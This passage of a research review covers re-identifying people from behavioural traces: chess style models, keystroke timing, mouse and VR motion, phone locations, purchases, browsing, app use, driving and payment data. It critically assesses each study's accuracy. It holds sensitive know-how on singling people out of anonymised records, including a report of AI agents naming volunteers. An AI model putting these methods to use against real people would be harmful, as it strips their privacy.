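Here M is the average of P and Q, and D is relative entropy. The result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that do not overlap.

The team fitted personal vectors for 16 leading players of the 20th century, which raised average move-matching accuracy only slightly, from 45.0% to 45.5%. They then let the models try out possible continuations before choosing a move. Accuracy fell to 26.3%, but the models came closer to each player's pattern, with the average distance falling from 0.141 to 0.101. For comparison, two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart on average.

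Sogliuzzo and colleagues see this as promising evidence that looking ahead brings the models closer to the players' styles, but they warn that the search may only spread the model's moves more evenly over the map. Another problem is that they compare each model only with the player it imitates, so a model that matches barely a quarter of that player's moves might have moved closer to all 16 players. The argument against relying on move-matching is sound, but the study does not show that its alternative measures personal style.

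A separate identification system can test more directly whether a model acts as a particular person would. *Robo-Saber* (2026) uses this test on a model that generates movements in a virtual-reality game. The identification system recognized the intended player significantly more often when the model had examples of that player's style, and more examples made the effect stronger.

### When models of two people meet

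A model that predicts a person's moves well against typical opponents may still fail to predict them against a particular opponent. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna withheld all 1,609 games that the eight had played against one another, built a model of each player from their games against other people, and had the models play one another. Hanna had to train the base network from scratch because existing networks might already have been trained on the withheld games.

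Hanna compared two ways of adapting the network to an individual player. The *vector method* replaces the player's rating with 128 numbers fitted to that player. The *re-ranking method* adjusts the scores of the general model's five most likely moves according to the player's preferences. With both methods, the network also uses a chess engine to discourage weak moves.

Both methods learned something specific to each player. On games against outsiders that Hanna had kept out of training, each of the eight players' moves fitted that player's own model better than any of the other seven. But the margin was tiny. With the vector method, knowing the player raised the probability of the move played by about 0.7% on average, as from 50% to 50.3%.

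Each of the 28 pairs of models then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared the simulated games with the real ones by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The re-ranking method was better at recovering the openings. With two generic elite models, the distance from the real openings was 0.555. Re-ranking reduced it to 0.437 and brought 27 of the 28 pairs closer to the real openings, while the vector method reduced it only to 0.537. For wins, draws and losses, the vector method reduced the distance from 0.164 to 0.150, and re-ranking made no difference. A combination of the two, which Hanna tried after seeing these results, kept most of both improvements.

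To check that the improvement depended on pairing each model with its own player, Hanna assigned the eight models to the eight players in all 40,320 possible ways. With the re-ranking method, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other. For matching the real game results, the correct assignment ranked 143rd with the vector method and 8,096th with the re-ranking method, so the models captured much less about who would win.

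The distances are hard to interpret because there were few real games. Each pair had played only 25 to 131 games, and Hanna calculated that even a perfect model would show an average distance of about 0.32 for openings. The same calculation for the generic models gave 0.38, so about half of the improvement in openings may be because the personal models' openings are easier to estimate from few games. This can't easily explain why the correct assignment came first, because every assignment used the same eight models.

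The models' success in recovering openings is not very surprising, since elite players have well-documented repertoires that they also use against other opponents. A harder test would compare the models with a simple tally of each player's usual openings. The study did not measure how closely the models reproduced the rest of the game. The models also could not resign or agree to a draw, although many elite games end in one of those ways.

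The models also could not adapt to a particular rival, for example by preparing a special opening for Carlsen, because they received the opponent's rating but not their identity. Hanna cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from such adaptation and how much from flaws in the individual models. Eight players are also a very small group, and the 28 pairs are not independent tests because each player appears in seven of them. Hanna cautions that the results may not hold for weaker players or outside chess.

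## Typing rhythm, pointer movements and body motion

In Zhang's study of a shooter game, habits of aiming and movement identified players far better than tactics did. Most research on typing, mouse use and body motion also concerns physical habits. Researchers in this field, called *behavioral biometrics*, usually want to check that the person using an account is its owner.

### What a keystroke record contains

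A keystroke record lists each key with the times at which the typist pressed and released it. An ordinary web page can collect these times without special hardware. Suppose someone presses H, releases it after 90 milliseconds, presses E 50 milliseconds later and releases E after another 80. The *hold times* are 90 and 80 milliseconds, and the *gap* between the keys is 50. Fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the gap negative.

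Hold times and short gaps between keys are mostly motor habits, while longer pauses and deletions can reflect decisions about what to write. According to *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026), people composing a text type in bursts, with 100 to 200 milliseconds between keys, stop for one to five seconds to plan, and go back to delete and rewrite.

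Condrey, who works for a writing-verification company, also measures whether people pause longer before more complex words. The rank correlation between complexity and pause length is 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing a text and below 0.15 for people copying one. These ranges come from different datasets, so differences in the people and tasks may explain some of the gap. In a test on essays by 4,971 writers, a simple model with seven timing measures separated real composition from copied or faked typing with an AUC of 0.83.

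Decisions therefore do affect keystroke records, but Condrey's test is meant to detect whether someone is composing, not to identify them. The largest identification studies use data that Aalto University in Finland collected from 168,000 people, who memorized and typed short English sentences chosen at random from a set of 1,525. Because the typists did not decide what to write, these studies are evidence about motor habits, though how people correct mistakes may also contribute slightly to the results.

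### How TypeNet turns 50 keystrokes into a vector

Recognizing people from varied text used to require a lot of typing. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1997 system whose accuracy fell from 90% to 23% when people typed varied text instead of a fixed phrase. A 2005 method did better, but it needed up to 14 samples per person, each 700 to 900 keystrokes long.

TypeNet works with five samples of 50 keystrokes. For each keystroke, the network receives the key, its hold time, the gap before the next key, and the times from press to press and release to release. It is a recurrent network, so it reads the keystrokes in order and carries information from one to the next. It then outputs a vector of 128 numbers.

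Acien and colleagues trained the network on pairs of samples, half from the same person and half from two different people. If d is the distance between the two vectors, the loss is

same person: L = ½ d²

different people: L = ½ [max(0, 1.5 − d)]²

The first formula pulls a person's samples together, while the second pushes different people's samples apart until they are 1.5 units from each other, where the loss becomes zero. The network learns to compare typists in general, so it can handle new people without further training. To check someone's identity, the system uses the average distance between the new sample and that person's reference samples.

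TypeNet was trained on typing data from 68,000 people and tested on others. Its equal error rate was 4.8% with 1,000 test users and stayed below 5.1% with 100,000. This small increase does not mean that TypeNet could find one typist among 100,000.

The error fell from 7.6% with one reference sample to 3.7% with ten. Raising the limit from 50 to 150 keystrokes per sample made little difference, but the sentences had at most 70 characters, so the higher limit usually added little typing.

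### Results since TypeNet

A public competition, the Keystroke Verification Challenge, has since made it easier to compare systems. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge, which tests every system on the same 15,000 desktop typists and 5,000 phone typists from the Aalto data. Each person has five reference sentences and ten query sentences, with a median length of 48 keystrokes. Half of the impostors are of the same gender and age group as the person they are compared with.

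The best of the eight systems in the published ranking had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktops and 3.61% on phones with one threshold for everyone. With a separate threshold for each person, the rates fell to 0.77% and 1.03%. TypeNet's original 4.8% was also an average of personal error rates, so it is best compared with the 0.77%.

Personal thresholds make the results look better than a working system could achieve, because the organizers chose each person's threshold using the test scores. A working system would have to set each threshold in advance from a few reference samples.

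The equal error rate also doesn't measure how the system performs when security matters more than convenience. At a threshold that accepted 1% of impostors, the winning system rejected 12% of genuine desktop samples. At a threshold that accepted only 0.1%, it rejected 44% of genuine samples on desktops and 64% on phones. It was slightly less accurate for women than for men on both devices.

### An error rate far below the rest

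*Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (Momeni and BabaAli, 2023) reports a much lower error on the same Aalto desktop data, with an equal error rate of 0.0186% using ten reference samples and personal thresholds. The results in the table use five reference samples. The second row shows a later version of TypeNet that the challenge organizers entered as a baseline.

| System | One threshold for everyone | Personal thresholds |
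|---|---|---|
| TypeNet, 2020 | not reported | 4.8% |
| TypeNet in the challenge | 6.76% | 2.71% |
| Challenge winner | 3.33% | 0.77% |
| Momeni and BabaAli | 0.18% | 0.025% |

Momeni and BabaAli's error is about 19 times lower than the challenge winner's with a shared threshold and 31 times lower with personal thresholds, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap. The challenge used more closely matched impostors, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

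Momeni and BabaAli attribute the result to their training method. They trained the network on triplets, each with two samples from one person and one from someone else. With ordinary triplet training and straight-line distances between vectors, the error was 0.76%, almost the same as the challenge winner's. Comparing the vectors by angle reduced it to 0.28%, and using every possible triplet in each training batch reduced it to 0.025%. Better training may well help, but the two best challenge systems also used advanced loss functions, one of them based on angles, and their errors were much higher than 0.025%.

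The network may instead have identified people by something other than their typing. Each person typed all their sentences in one sitting on one device, so each person's samples may share traces of the browser's clock or the keyboard's electronics. The challenge systems could have used the same traces, so this would explain the gap only if those systems did not use them. A mistake in preparing the data could also produce an error this low. The cause is unknown, and Momeni and BabaAli recommend testing the model on other datasets. Without such a test, their result is weak evidence about how well typing identifies people.

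Some error rates are low because the test is easy. Wahab, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Breadth and Depth on Performance of Siamese Neural Network*, report an error rate of 0.7% on a dataset in which 51 people each typed the same ten-character password 400 times. Every comparison involves the same keys in the same order, and so much practice probably makes each person's rhythm more regular. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be on ordinary writing.

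### Ordinary writing, later weeks and other devices

TypeNet did much worse outside the Aalto data. Wahab and colleagues cite a test on 103 people typing without a set task, in which TypeNet's error was 26.8%. A method from earlier work on the same dataset had reached 7.9%, so the typing did contain identifying information. Much of the problem was therefore that what TypeNet had learned from copied sentences did not transfer well.

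Time also makes people harder to recognize. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. They then compared samples from the same week and from different weeks, using four methods:

| Method | Same week | Seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Simple distance between timings | 21.0% | 33.1% |
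| Decision trees | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| Recurrent network, similar to TypeNet | 27.2% | 37.1% |
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 25.5% |

The chance of a wrong decision rose by about 1.7 percentage points per week. Even the same-week errors were much higher than in the challenge, partly because the two neural networks had only about 51 people to learn from in each test. But a lack of training data can't explain the increase over time, because the simple distance method needs no training and its error also rose, by 12 percentage points.

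In the fifth week, during a COVID-19 lockdown, the participants switched from university computers to their own. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that the switch added only about half a point to the error, and the effect of time remained when they accounted for it. The participants may have changed their rhythm as they got used to the passwords, which would make the results less relevant to text that people type only once. For a password check, the practical remedy is to collect new reference samples regularly.

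A change of device can be a larger problem than the lockdown figure suggests, especially when the size of the keyboard changes. Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, tried to recognize 114 people on a tablet partly from their typing on a phone. For each person, they trained a small network to convert phone timings into the timings expected on a tablet. They then trained a classifier on the converted phone samples and some real tablet samples.

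The equal error rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.7% and 35.0% for two earlier methods. Adding phone data to tablet data without the conversion step gave a rate of 27.0%. The system also needed a lot of typing on the new device. The team used about 27 tablet samples per person, each with 150 keystrokes, to build and tune it. That is roughly 4,000 keystrokes, compared with 250 in TypeNet's reference set. Phones and tablets both have touchscreens, and the study does not test the move from a phone to a physical keyboard.

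### Mouse movements and phone sensors

A mouse record contains the cursor's position over time, from which an analyst can calculate the speed, acceleration and curve of each movement. *BEACON* (2026) reports that networks identified the shooter-game players in its dataset more than half the time from ten seconds of mouse movement. It attributes this to the shape and acceleration of their aiming movements, which the system recorded over 500 times a second. Schneider and colleagues' test was larger, with 2,000 players of a platform game, but their system also used the keyboard.

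Both results come from games, where people make the same fast movements thousands of times. Someone reading email moves the mouse less often and for more varied reasons, so the accuracy may not carry over to office work.

Phones also have motion sensors, which record how the device moves while the owner types or swipes. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) describes an early system, HMOG, that made substantially fewer errors by combining typing times with sensor readings. Such systems recognize how a person holds and touches a phone, which may change when the person is walking or lying down.

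### Head and hand motion in virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset has to track its user's head and hands to draw the scene correctly, so it records body motion whenever someone uses it. In shared virtual worlds, the headset sends the data to a game server, which passes it on so other players can see the person move. The headset maker, the game company and other players could therefore all try to identify someone from the same data.

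The largest test is *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It used gameplay recordings that 55,541 people had uploaded to a public leaderboard for Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music.

For each slice, the researchers summarized the position and rotation of the head and both hands during the second before and the second after the cut. They added 22 measures of the block and the cut, such as the block's position and the angle and speed of the saber. Models based on decision trees then picked the most likely player. Five minutes of training data per person were enough to produce these results:

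| Motion from the unknown player | Top-1 accuracy among 55,541 people |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.5% |
| 10 seconds | 73.2% |
| 1 minute | 92.8% |
| 100 seconds | 94.3% |

The training and test sessions were separate and almost always came from different days. This makes the test harder than the typing challenge, where each person's data came from one sitting. But the test was closed-set, meaning that everyone in it also appeared in the training data, and people usually play on the same headset. Accuracy differed between headset models, so the system may partly be recognizing the equipment.

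The most useful individual measures were of height and arm length. Nair and colleagues estimate that eight of them provide about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish around 4,000 people. Identifying one person among 55,541 takes 15.8 bits, so the model must also have used other information. The team attributes 74% of the model's information gain to movement, 23% to fixed body measurements and 3% to the details of the blocks and cuts. This split is approximate because arm length also affects how a person moves.

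More experienced players were easier to identify. Accuracy was above 99.5% for the roughly 5,000 players with at least 100 recordings, and much lower for those with five or fewer. Each player contributed the same amount of training data, so Nair and colleagues suggest that practice makes people's movements more consistent.

In Beat Saber, the game determines which block players should hit, in which direction and when, so they have little room for choice. The study is strong evidence that bodies and motor habits identify people, but it provides almost no evidence about decision style. The game's repetition also helps identification, since the system can compare how different people perform nearly the same action. Nair and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other virtual-reality applications.

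### Commercial use

Companies were already selling identity checks based on typing when TypeNet appeared. Acien and colleagues mention Google's $7 million investment in one such start-up, TypingDNA, and a forecast that the market would grow from $130 million to $755 million by 2025. These figures show commercial interest but don't measure how well the products work.

Stragapede and colleagues suggest using typing rhythm to check who is taking an online exam and to link the accounts of people who harass others. Momeni and BabaAli also suggest using it to verify bank transactions and the identity of remote employees. None of the typing studies above measures errors among a company's actual customers, employees or exam candidates.

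The challenge results give a rough idea of what a bank could expect if thieves made 100 out of 100,000 desktop logins. With the winning system set to accept 1% of impostors, the bank would catch 99 of the thieves' logins but also flag about 11,950 genuine ones. If it accepted 10%, it would catch 90 and flag only about 510 genuine ones. The second setting could be useful if a flagged customer only had to enter an extra code, but it would be harder to justify if an exam service treated the flag as proof of cheating.

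This calculation is optimistic because real customers log in weeks apart and change devices. It also assumes that thieves don't try to imitate their victims. Condrey cites a study in which untrained people, helped by software that showed them how to adjust their rhythm, got past typing checks at least 80% of the time. In Condrey's own earlier work, artificially generated timings fooled five classifiers in at least 99.8% of attempts.

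## Places visited, websites opened, apps used and goods bought

A phone company's call log shows where someone was and when, and a shop's sales record shows what they bought and when. Anyone trying to recognize a person in these records has to rely on that person's choices and routines, because the records don't contain the body movements that typing and motion studies use to identify people.

There are two main ways to identify a person from these records. One is to match a few known facts about the person to a record, such as a time and place at which someone saw them. The other is to compare habits across two sets of data, which works even when the sets come from different months.

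### A few known places or purchases

Mobile phone companies log which antenna handles each call or text. Farzanehfar and colleagues studied three months of these logs for one million people, with times rounded to the hour and locations to about a square kilometer. Two random points, each a time and location, were enough to single out 69% of people, three were enough for 93%, and four for 98%.

In a 2015 study by de Montjoye and colleagues, cited in *WebPII* (2026), just the shop and date of four card payments were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million people. Women were easier to single out than men, according to *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025).

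The rarer a fact about someone is, the more it helps to identify them. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018) examined which apps 3.5 million phone users opened over a year. Four apps picked at random from a person's list singled out only 21.8% of users, because so many people use the same popular apps. The four least popular apps on each person's list singled out 91.2%. Achieving the higher figure requires knowing the rarest apps a person uses, which usually requires a copy of the whole list. An acquaintance who has glanced at the phone a few times is more likely to have noticed the popular ones.

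### From one million people to a whole country

A trace that is unique among one million people may match someone else's in a national dataset. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. His method assumes that every record is either unique or matches exactly one other. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the method on their own data, in which two points singled out 86% of 200,000 people. From that figure, the method predicts that two points would single out 30% of one million people, but the measured share was about 70%.

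The team simulated larger populations by giving each person ten neighboring antennas and a number of phone records. Each record is assigned a time drawn from the population's weekly pattern and one of the person's ten antennas, with a few of the ten chosen most often. In a population of 60 million, four points would single out an estimated 93% of people.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the simulation. When the team varied two of the simulation's inputs for a population of 20 million, the share of unique people ranged from 43% to 100%, with an average of 88%. The main version may also slightly overestimate uniqueness. It gives about 99% for 20 million people, compared with 98% measured among one million, but uniqueness should fall as people are added.

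Farzanehfar and colleagues therefore also calculated a lower bound, which does not depend on the simulation. As in the formula Rocher and colleagues use, a person's chance of being unique falls as the population grows, but each additional person lowers it by less than the one before. The average across everyone falls in the same way, so its curve flattens out and stays above a straight line that continues its current slope. The team measured the slope between 900,000 and one million people and extended the line to 60 million, which gave a lower bound of 22%.

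The 22% is a lower bound. The true value would be that low only if each additional million people kept lowering uniqueness by about 1.3 percentage points. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another, which is not true of couples and families, but the team considers this effect negligible in large datasets. The bound is good evidence that some people remain unique even in a large population. The stronger claim, that nearly everyone would still be unique, rests on the simulation.

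The team also shuffled each person's trace so that the places they had visited were paired with the wrong times. This barely changed how unique the traces were. People differ mostly in which places they visit, and a person's set of places can still be recognizable months later.

### Matching habits instead of shared points

Matching on shared points requires knowing where a person was during the period that the dataset covers. Profile matching avoids this by comparing how often a person does each thing. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* illustrates the idea with people who divide their time between a dormitory, a restaurant and a library. One row below comes from an unnamed record, and the other four describe known people on a different day:

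| Person | Dormitory | Restaurant | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Jill | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| John | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Mary | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Mike | 15% | 20% | 65% |

The unnamed person is most likely Jill. Tournier and de Montjoye built a model that makes this comparison among hundreds of thousands of people. It measures how much uncertainty arises when two profiles are mixed together:

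d(X, Y) = H(λX + (1 − λ)Y) − [λH(X) + (1 − λ)H(Y)]

X and Y are the two profiles, and λ sets the share of each in the mixture. H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard it is to guess where a person with a given profile will be. Mixing two identical profiles adds no uncertainty, so d is zero. Mixing the profiles of someone who is usually in the dormitory and someone who is usually in the library makes the person's location much harder to guess, so d is large.

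When λ is ½, d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Sogliuzzo and colleagues used to compare chess players. With this λ, d between the unnamed profile in the example and Jill's is 0.003 bits, compared with 0.14 for John's, 0.29 for Mary's and 0.32 for Mike's.

A real profile contains several distributions, such as one over places and one over times of day. The model calculates d for each distribution and adds the results, giving more weight to the distributions that best distinguish people. It learns the weights and the values of λ from the traces of 10,000 people, with each trace split into two periods. Training adjusts them to make a person's two profiles closer to each other than either is to the most similar stranger's. Because the weights are the same for everyone, the model can compare people who weren't in the training data.

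Tournier and de Montjoye tested the model on the phone records of 500,000 people, with about 51 points per person per week. The search starts with a known person and looks for their record among unnamed ones, the reverse of the chess tests. The unnamed records covered ten weeks, and the data on the known person came from the following five weeks. The model ranked the right record first 79% of the time and in the top ten 93% of the time. Among 85,000 customers of the online grocery service Instacart, it ranked the right purchase history first 65% of the time.

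Accuracy fell steadily, by 0.93 percentage points for each week of gap, over the nine weeks that the team could test. At that rate, it would be about 71% after nine weeks. The team could not test whether the decline continues at the same pace over a year, by which time more people will have moved house or changed jobs.

The model also estimates how likely its best match is to be correct, based on how much closer that match is than the runner-up. When this estimate was above 95%, about 5% of the location matches were wrong. The error rate stayed below 5% when there was only a 50% chance that the person was in the dataset, provided the model accounted for that chance. Someone using the model could therefore keep only the matches with high estimates.

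It beat six earlier methods by at least 13 percentage points. The earlier methods that tracked the order of a person's movements did worse than those that only compared how often the person visited each place. There may be too few records per day for their order to help.

Both periods came from the same phone records. For ethical, legal and contractual reasons, Tournier and de Montjoye did not try to match those records with other sources, such as social media posts. Naming the person behind a location trace is a further step. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), AI agents did this for 18 of 43 volunteers.

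### Websites

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, studied 2,148 Germans whose browsing a panel company had recorded, with their consent, throughout October 2018. For 95% of them, no one else in the study had the same four most-visited sites, in any order. When the team revealed a person's top sites one at a time in random order, an average of 2.45 sites was enough to single the person out.

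Most of these people shared their favorite site with someone else, so their combination of sites is what makes them unique. Even when the team kept only visits to the 100 most popular sites, 82% of people had a unique top five. A company with trackers on a limited number of large sites could therefore tell most of these people apart. However, the pool of people is small, and the study found that uniqueness falls slightly as the pool grows.

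Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether the lists persist over time by comparing each person's most-visited sites in two consecutive periods, using about ten hours of browsing. They report success rates of 60% with lists of five sites, 80% with ten and 90% with fifteen.

The 90% is hard to interpret. According to the paper, a person counts as re-identified only if both lists contain exactly the same sites. Under that rule, longer lists should usually match less often, because more sites can differ. The team may have used a looser rule than it describes. The two periods were also consecutive, and Oliveira and colleagues don't say whether the lists remain recognizable over months.

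Elsaghbini and colleagues used the same month of browsing records to compare methods of identifying users. The best, a neural network, reached 89.8%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 84.8%, while a linear classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature, reached 30.5%. Combinations of features, such as which sites someone opens at which hour, therefore seem to identify people much better than the same features taken separately.

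The 89.8% is weak evidence of how long browsing habits last, because the training and test sessions came from the same short period. The study kept only each user's first 50 sessions. Even with a 30-second rather than two-second cutoff, users averaged about 33 sessions a day, so 50 sessions probably cover only a day or two for a typical user. The system may have recognized what someone was doing that day as much as their lasting habits.

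Browsing is predictable mostly because people keep returning to the same sites. The simplest method for predicting the next site follows links between users and sites and favors those the user has just visited. It was right 71.4% of the time. A neural network that also used the last ten visits, in order, reached 79.4%. Adding a language model's description of each user's interests raised this to 80.2%, but Elsaghbini and colleagues say that gain could be due to chance variation between training runs.

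### Apps

Results for app use are weaker. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from one sec, an app that asks people to pause before they open apps they find distracting. They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half and described each half by each app's share of openings, the switches between apps and the times of use. For each earlier half, they then ranked the later halves by similarity.

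| Group | People | Top-1 accuracy | Using times alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adolescents | 243 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| Young people in Germany | 262 | 21.8% | 13.7% | 0.4% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.07% |

These figures are consistent with the 91% that Sekara and colleagues found. They tested whether a few apps taken from a list are enough to pick out that list among millions, but Schmitt and colleagues had to recognize a person in records from a later period. Schmitt and colleagues also had much less data, because one sec logs only the apps that a person has set it to monitor, on average fewer than four.

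Schmitt and colleagues also used a simple method, comparing the descriptions directly. Tournier and de Montjoye trained their model to find the features that distinguish people, and a model trained this way might do better on Schmitt and colleagues' logs.

The times at which people open apps carry a surprising amount of information, although some of it may reflect time zones rather than habits. The worldwide logs use a single universal clock, so people in Tokyo and London appear active at different hours even if their daily routines are the same. In the Danish group, the app one sec began interrupting people after two weeks, and daily openings fell from about 44 to 29. This may have made the two halves harder to match, but it cannot explain the similar accuracy in the German group, which had interruptions from the start.

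### Which traces and which people are easiest to recognize

Three of the studies matched people across separate periods, which makes it possible to compare different kinds of records:

| Record | Data per person | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | 51 points a week | 500,000 | 79% |
| Online groceries | about one basket every two weeks | 85,000 | 65% |
| App openings worldwide | about 25 a day | 1,467 | 15% |

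The app logs contain far more events than the grocery records but identify people much less well, so the quantity of data clearly isn't decisive. One likely reason is that a basket combines several items from a large catalog, while an app opening in these logs is usually a choice among three or four apps. This fits the calculation by Takbiri and colleagues, in which having more options per choice sharply reduces the number of choices needed to identify someone. The different matching methods probably also account for some of the gap.

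Groceries still identify people less well than locations, despite the smaller pool. Tournier and de Montjoye suggest this is partly because there are far fewer purchases than phone records, and because many shoppers pick items from the first page the shop displays, which makes their baskets more alike. They also suggest that grocery habits may be less stable than commutes, especially for people who do most of their shopping in physical stores.

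Some people are also easier to identify than others. Tournier and de Montjoye found that, in the location data, the model identified about three-quarters of people in at least half of the tests. These people visited more places than the rest, with a median of 30 compared with 21, but stayed within a slightly smaller area. Someone who regularly visits many places near home has a more detailed profile than someone who only goes to work and back.

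The paper also says the easier group lived in less densely populated areas. But it reports smaller antenna cells for them, 7.2 square kilometers compared with 9.6, and small cells usually indicate a denser population. So it is unclear whether this group lived in more or less densely populated areas.

Demographic differences seem minor by comparison. Among the German web users, four sites were enough to single out 98% of men, 96% of women, and between 95% and 98% of people in each age group. The time of year had a larger effect on how many people could be singled out by their apps. With five random apps, Sekara and colleagues could single out about 15% more people in summer than in the rest of the year, which they attribute to people using more travel, weather and fitness apps on vacation.

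### Recognizing the driver or the road

Car data reflect both motor habits and choices of route, so it is hard to tell which of these a model uses to identify a driver. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected data from 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people in 115 car models. A device on the windshield filmed the road and recorded signals from the car, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the vehicle ahead. They removed all periods of automated driving.

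Given five minutes of driving data from each person, the best system identified 44% of drivers it had not seen in training, about 33 times the rate of random guessing. The reference and query data always came from different drives, so the system could not have relied on recognizing a single trip, but it could still have recognized a driver's car or usual roads.

Wang and colleagues tested how well a system could tell whether two one-minute clips came from the same driver. With ordinary pairs of clips, the AUC was 0.935. When both clips came from the same model of vehicle in similar traffic and at similar speeds, it fell to 0.811. That is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so people have recognizable driving habits, but part of the original score came from the vehicle and the conditions.

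A system that used only the video did just as well on ordinary pairs, with an AUC of 0.937, but its AUC fell to 0.675 in matched conditions. In a separate test on drivers of the same vehicle model, its AUC was 0.962, because each person still drove in their own places. The system was mostly recognizing roads. This still helps someone who wants to find a person, since routes identify people too, but it makes a high score from a dashboard camera weak evidence of a personal driving style.

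The study also found that the vector that was best at identifying drivers did not improve a model's forecasts of how a car would move over the next few seconds. When the team instead trained a driver summary for forecasting, the forecast error fell by between 0.4% and 1.4%.

Earlier studies of driving often reported much higher accuracy because they tested models on the same drives the models had learned from. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes in *TEMPEST*, using recordings of ten drivers on four drives each. Their system was right almost 100% of the time when they mixed data from all the drives at random. When they held back one whole drive for testing, accuracy was between 41% and 66%, depending on the drive.

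The same caution applies to the study's main result, 91.7% accuracy in identifying 45 truck drivers from one minute of driving. Each person drove only once, and the team trained the system on the first 80% of the drive and tested it on the rest. All the drivers used the same vehicle and route, so the system could not have used those to tell them apart, but it could have used the traffic and weather during each drive. With only one drive per person, the test cannot separate the effect of those conditions from that of the drivers' habits.

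### Models trained on payment records

Payment companies now train models on far more purchase data than any of the identification studies used. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model developed at Visa, whose network handles over 300 billion transactions a year. The model takes a card's payments in order and predicts the next one, including the merchant, the amount and the time since the last payment. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the Visa model was trained on six billion card transactions, and companies such as the bank Nubank have trained similar models.

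Predicting the merchant is difficult because there are more than 150 million possibilities. Scoring every merchant at every step would take too much memory, so during training the model has to pick the right merchant only from a random sample. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes a second Visa model, which can generate a series of future payments.

Each system uses one model for all cardholders, with no separate model or style vector for each person. The model bases its prediction on the card's history, much as a language model continues a text. Visa can therefore make a personal prediction for any card with a payment history, without the per-person training that the chess models need.

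Visa's published tests mainly measure how well its models detect abnormal payments and recommend merchants. *TREASURE* reports a 111% improvement over Visa's existing system for detecting abnormal payments, and *TransactionGPT* reports a 22% improvement on a similar task. These relative gains do not show how often the models correctly predict where a person will shop next.

The models also condense each card's history into a vector. Comparing these vectors might link two cards that belong to the same person, as style vectors link two sets of games by the same chess player. But Visa trained the models to predict payments, not to identify people, and the driving study found that a vector suited to one of these tasks can be useless for the other. Only a test on people known to hold two cards would show how well the comparison works.

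## From a successful test to a named person

In a test, researchers know who made each record, so they can count how often a system is right. Someone trying to identify a stranger can't check matches this way, and the task is usually harder. There may be many more candidates than in the test, and the stranger may not be among them. Even a correct match reveals the stranger's name only if the reference records include it.

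### How accuracy falls as the crowd grows

Rocher and colleagues published a scaling law in 2025 that forecasts a method's accuracy in larger pools of people from its accuracy in small ones. It starts from the simplest kind of matching, in which each person has a fixed *fingerprint*, such as a birth date and ZIP code or a set of browser settings. The method cannot tell apart people with the same fingerprint, so an analyst can only guess among them.

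On average, a group of any size therefore produces one correct match, whether it has four people at 25% each or ten people at 10% each. This gives a simple expression for top-1 accuracy:

accuracy = expected number of distinct groups / number of people

If a share pᵢ of the population has fingerprint i, the chance that at least one of n people has it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all possible fingerprints gives the expected number of groups:

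accuracy(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose there are 10,000 possible fingerprints, all equally common:

| People in the crowd | Expected distinct groups | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost 10,000 | 10% |

In the smallest crowd, most people have a unique fingerprint. Once the crowd is much larger than the number of different fingerprints, almost every newcomer shares one with someone already there, so the number of correct matches stops growing. Among 100,000 people, only about five would still be unique.

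Some fingerprints are more common than others, and the scaling law describes their distribution with two numbers. One is the entropy, which measures in bits how varied the fingerprints are. The other, *tail complexity*, measures how many people have rare fingerprints. If many do, newcomers keep bringing new fingerprints, so accuracy falls slowly as the pool grows. An analyst takes the method's accuracy at two or more pool sizes, finds the entropy and tail complexity that best fit those results, and uses them to calculate accuracy for a larger pool.

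For example, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Subtracting another 19 points for the last tenfold increase would give 61%. The lower forecast agrees with the simple case, in which about 2,150 equally common fingerprints would give 98%, 80% and 21% for the same three group sizes.

Rocher and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to part of a dataset and forecasting accuracy for the whole. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

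| Full crowd compared with the largest pool used for fitting | Exact fingerprints | A few known points | Machine-learning matching |
|---|---|---|---|
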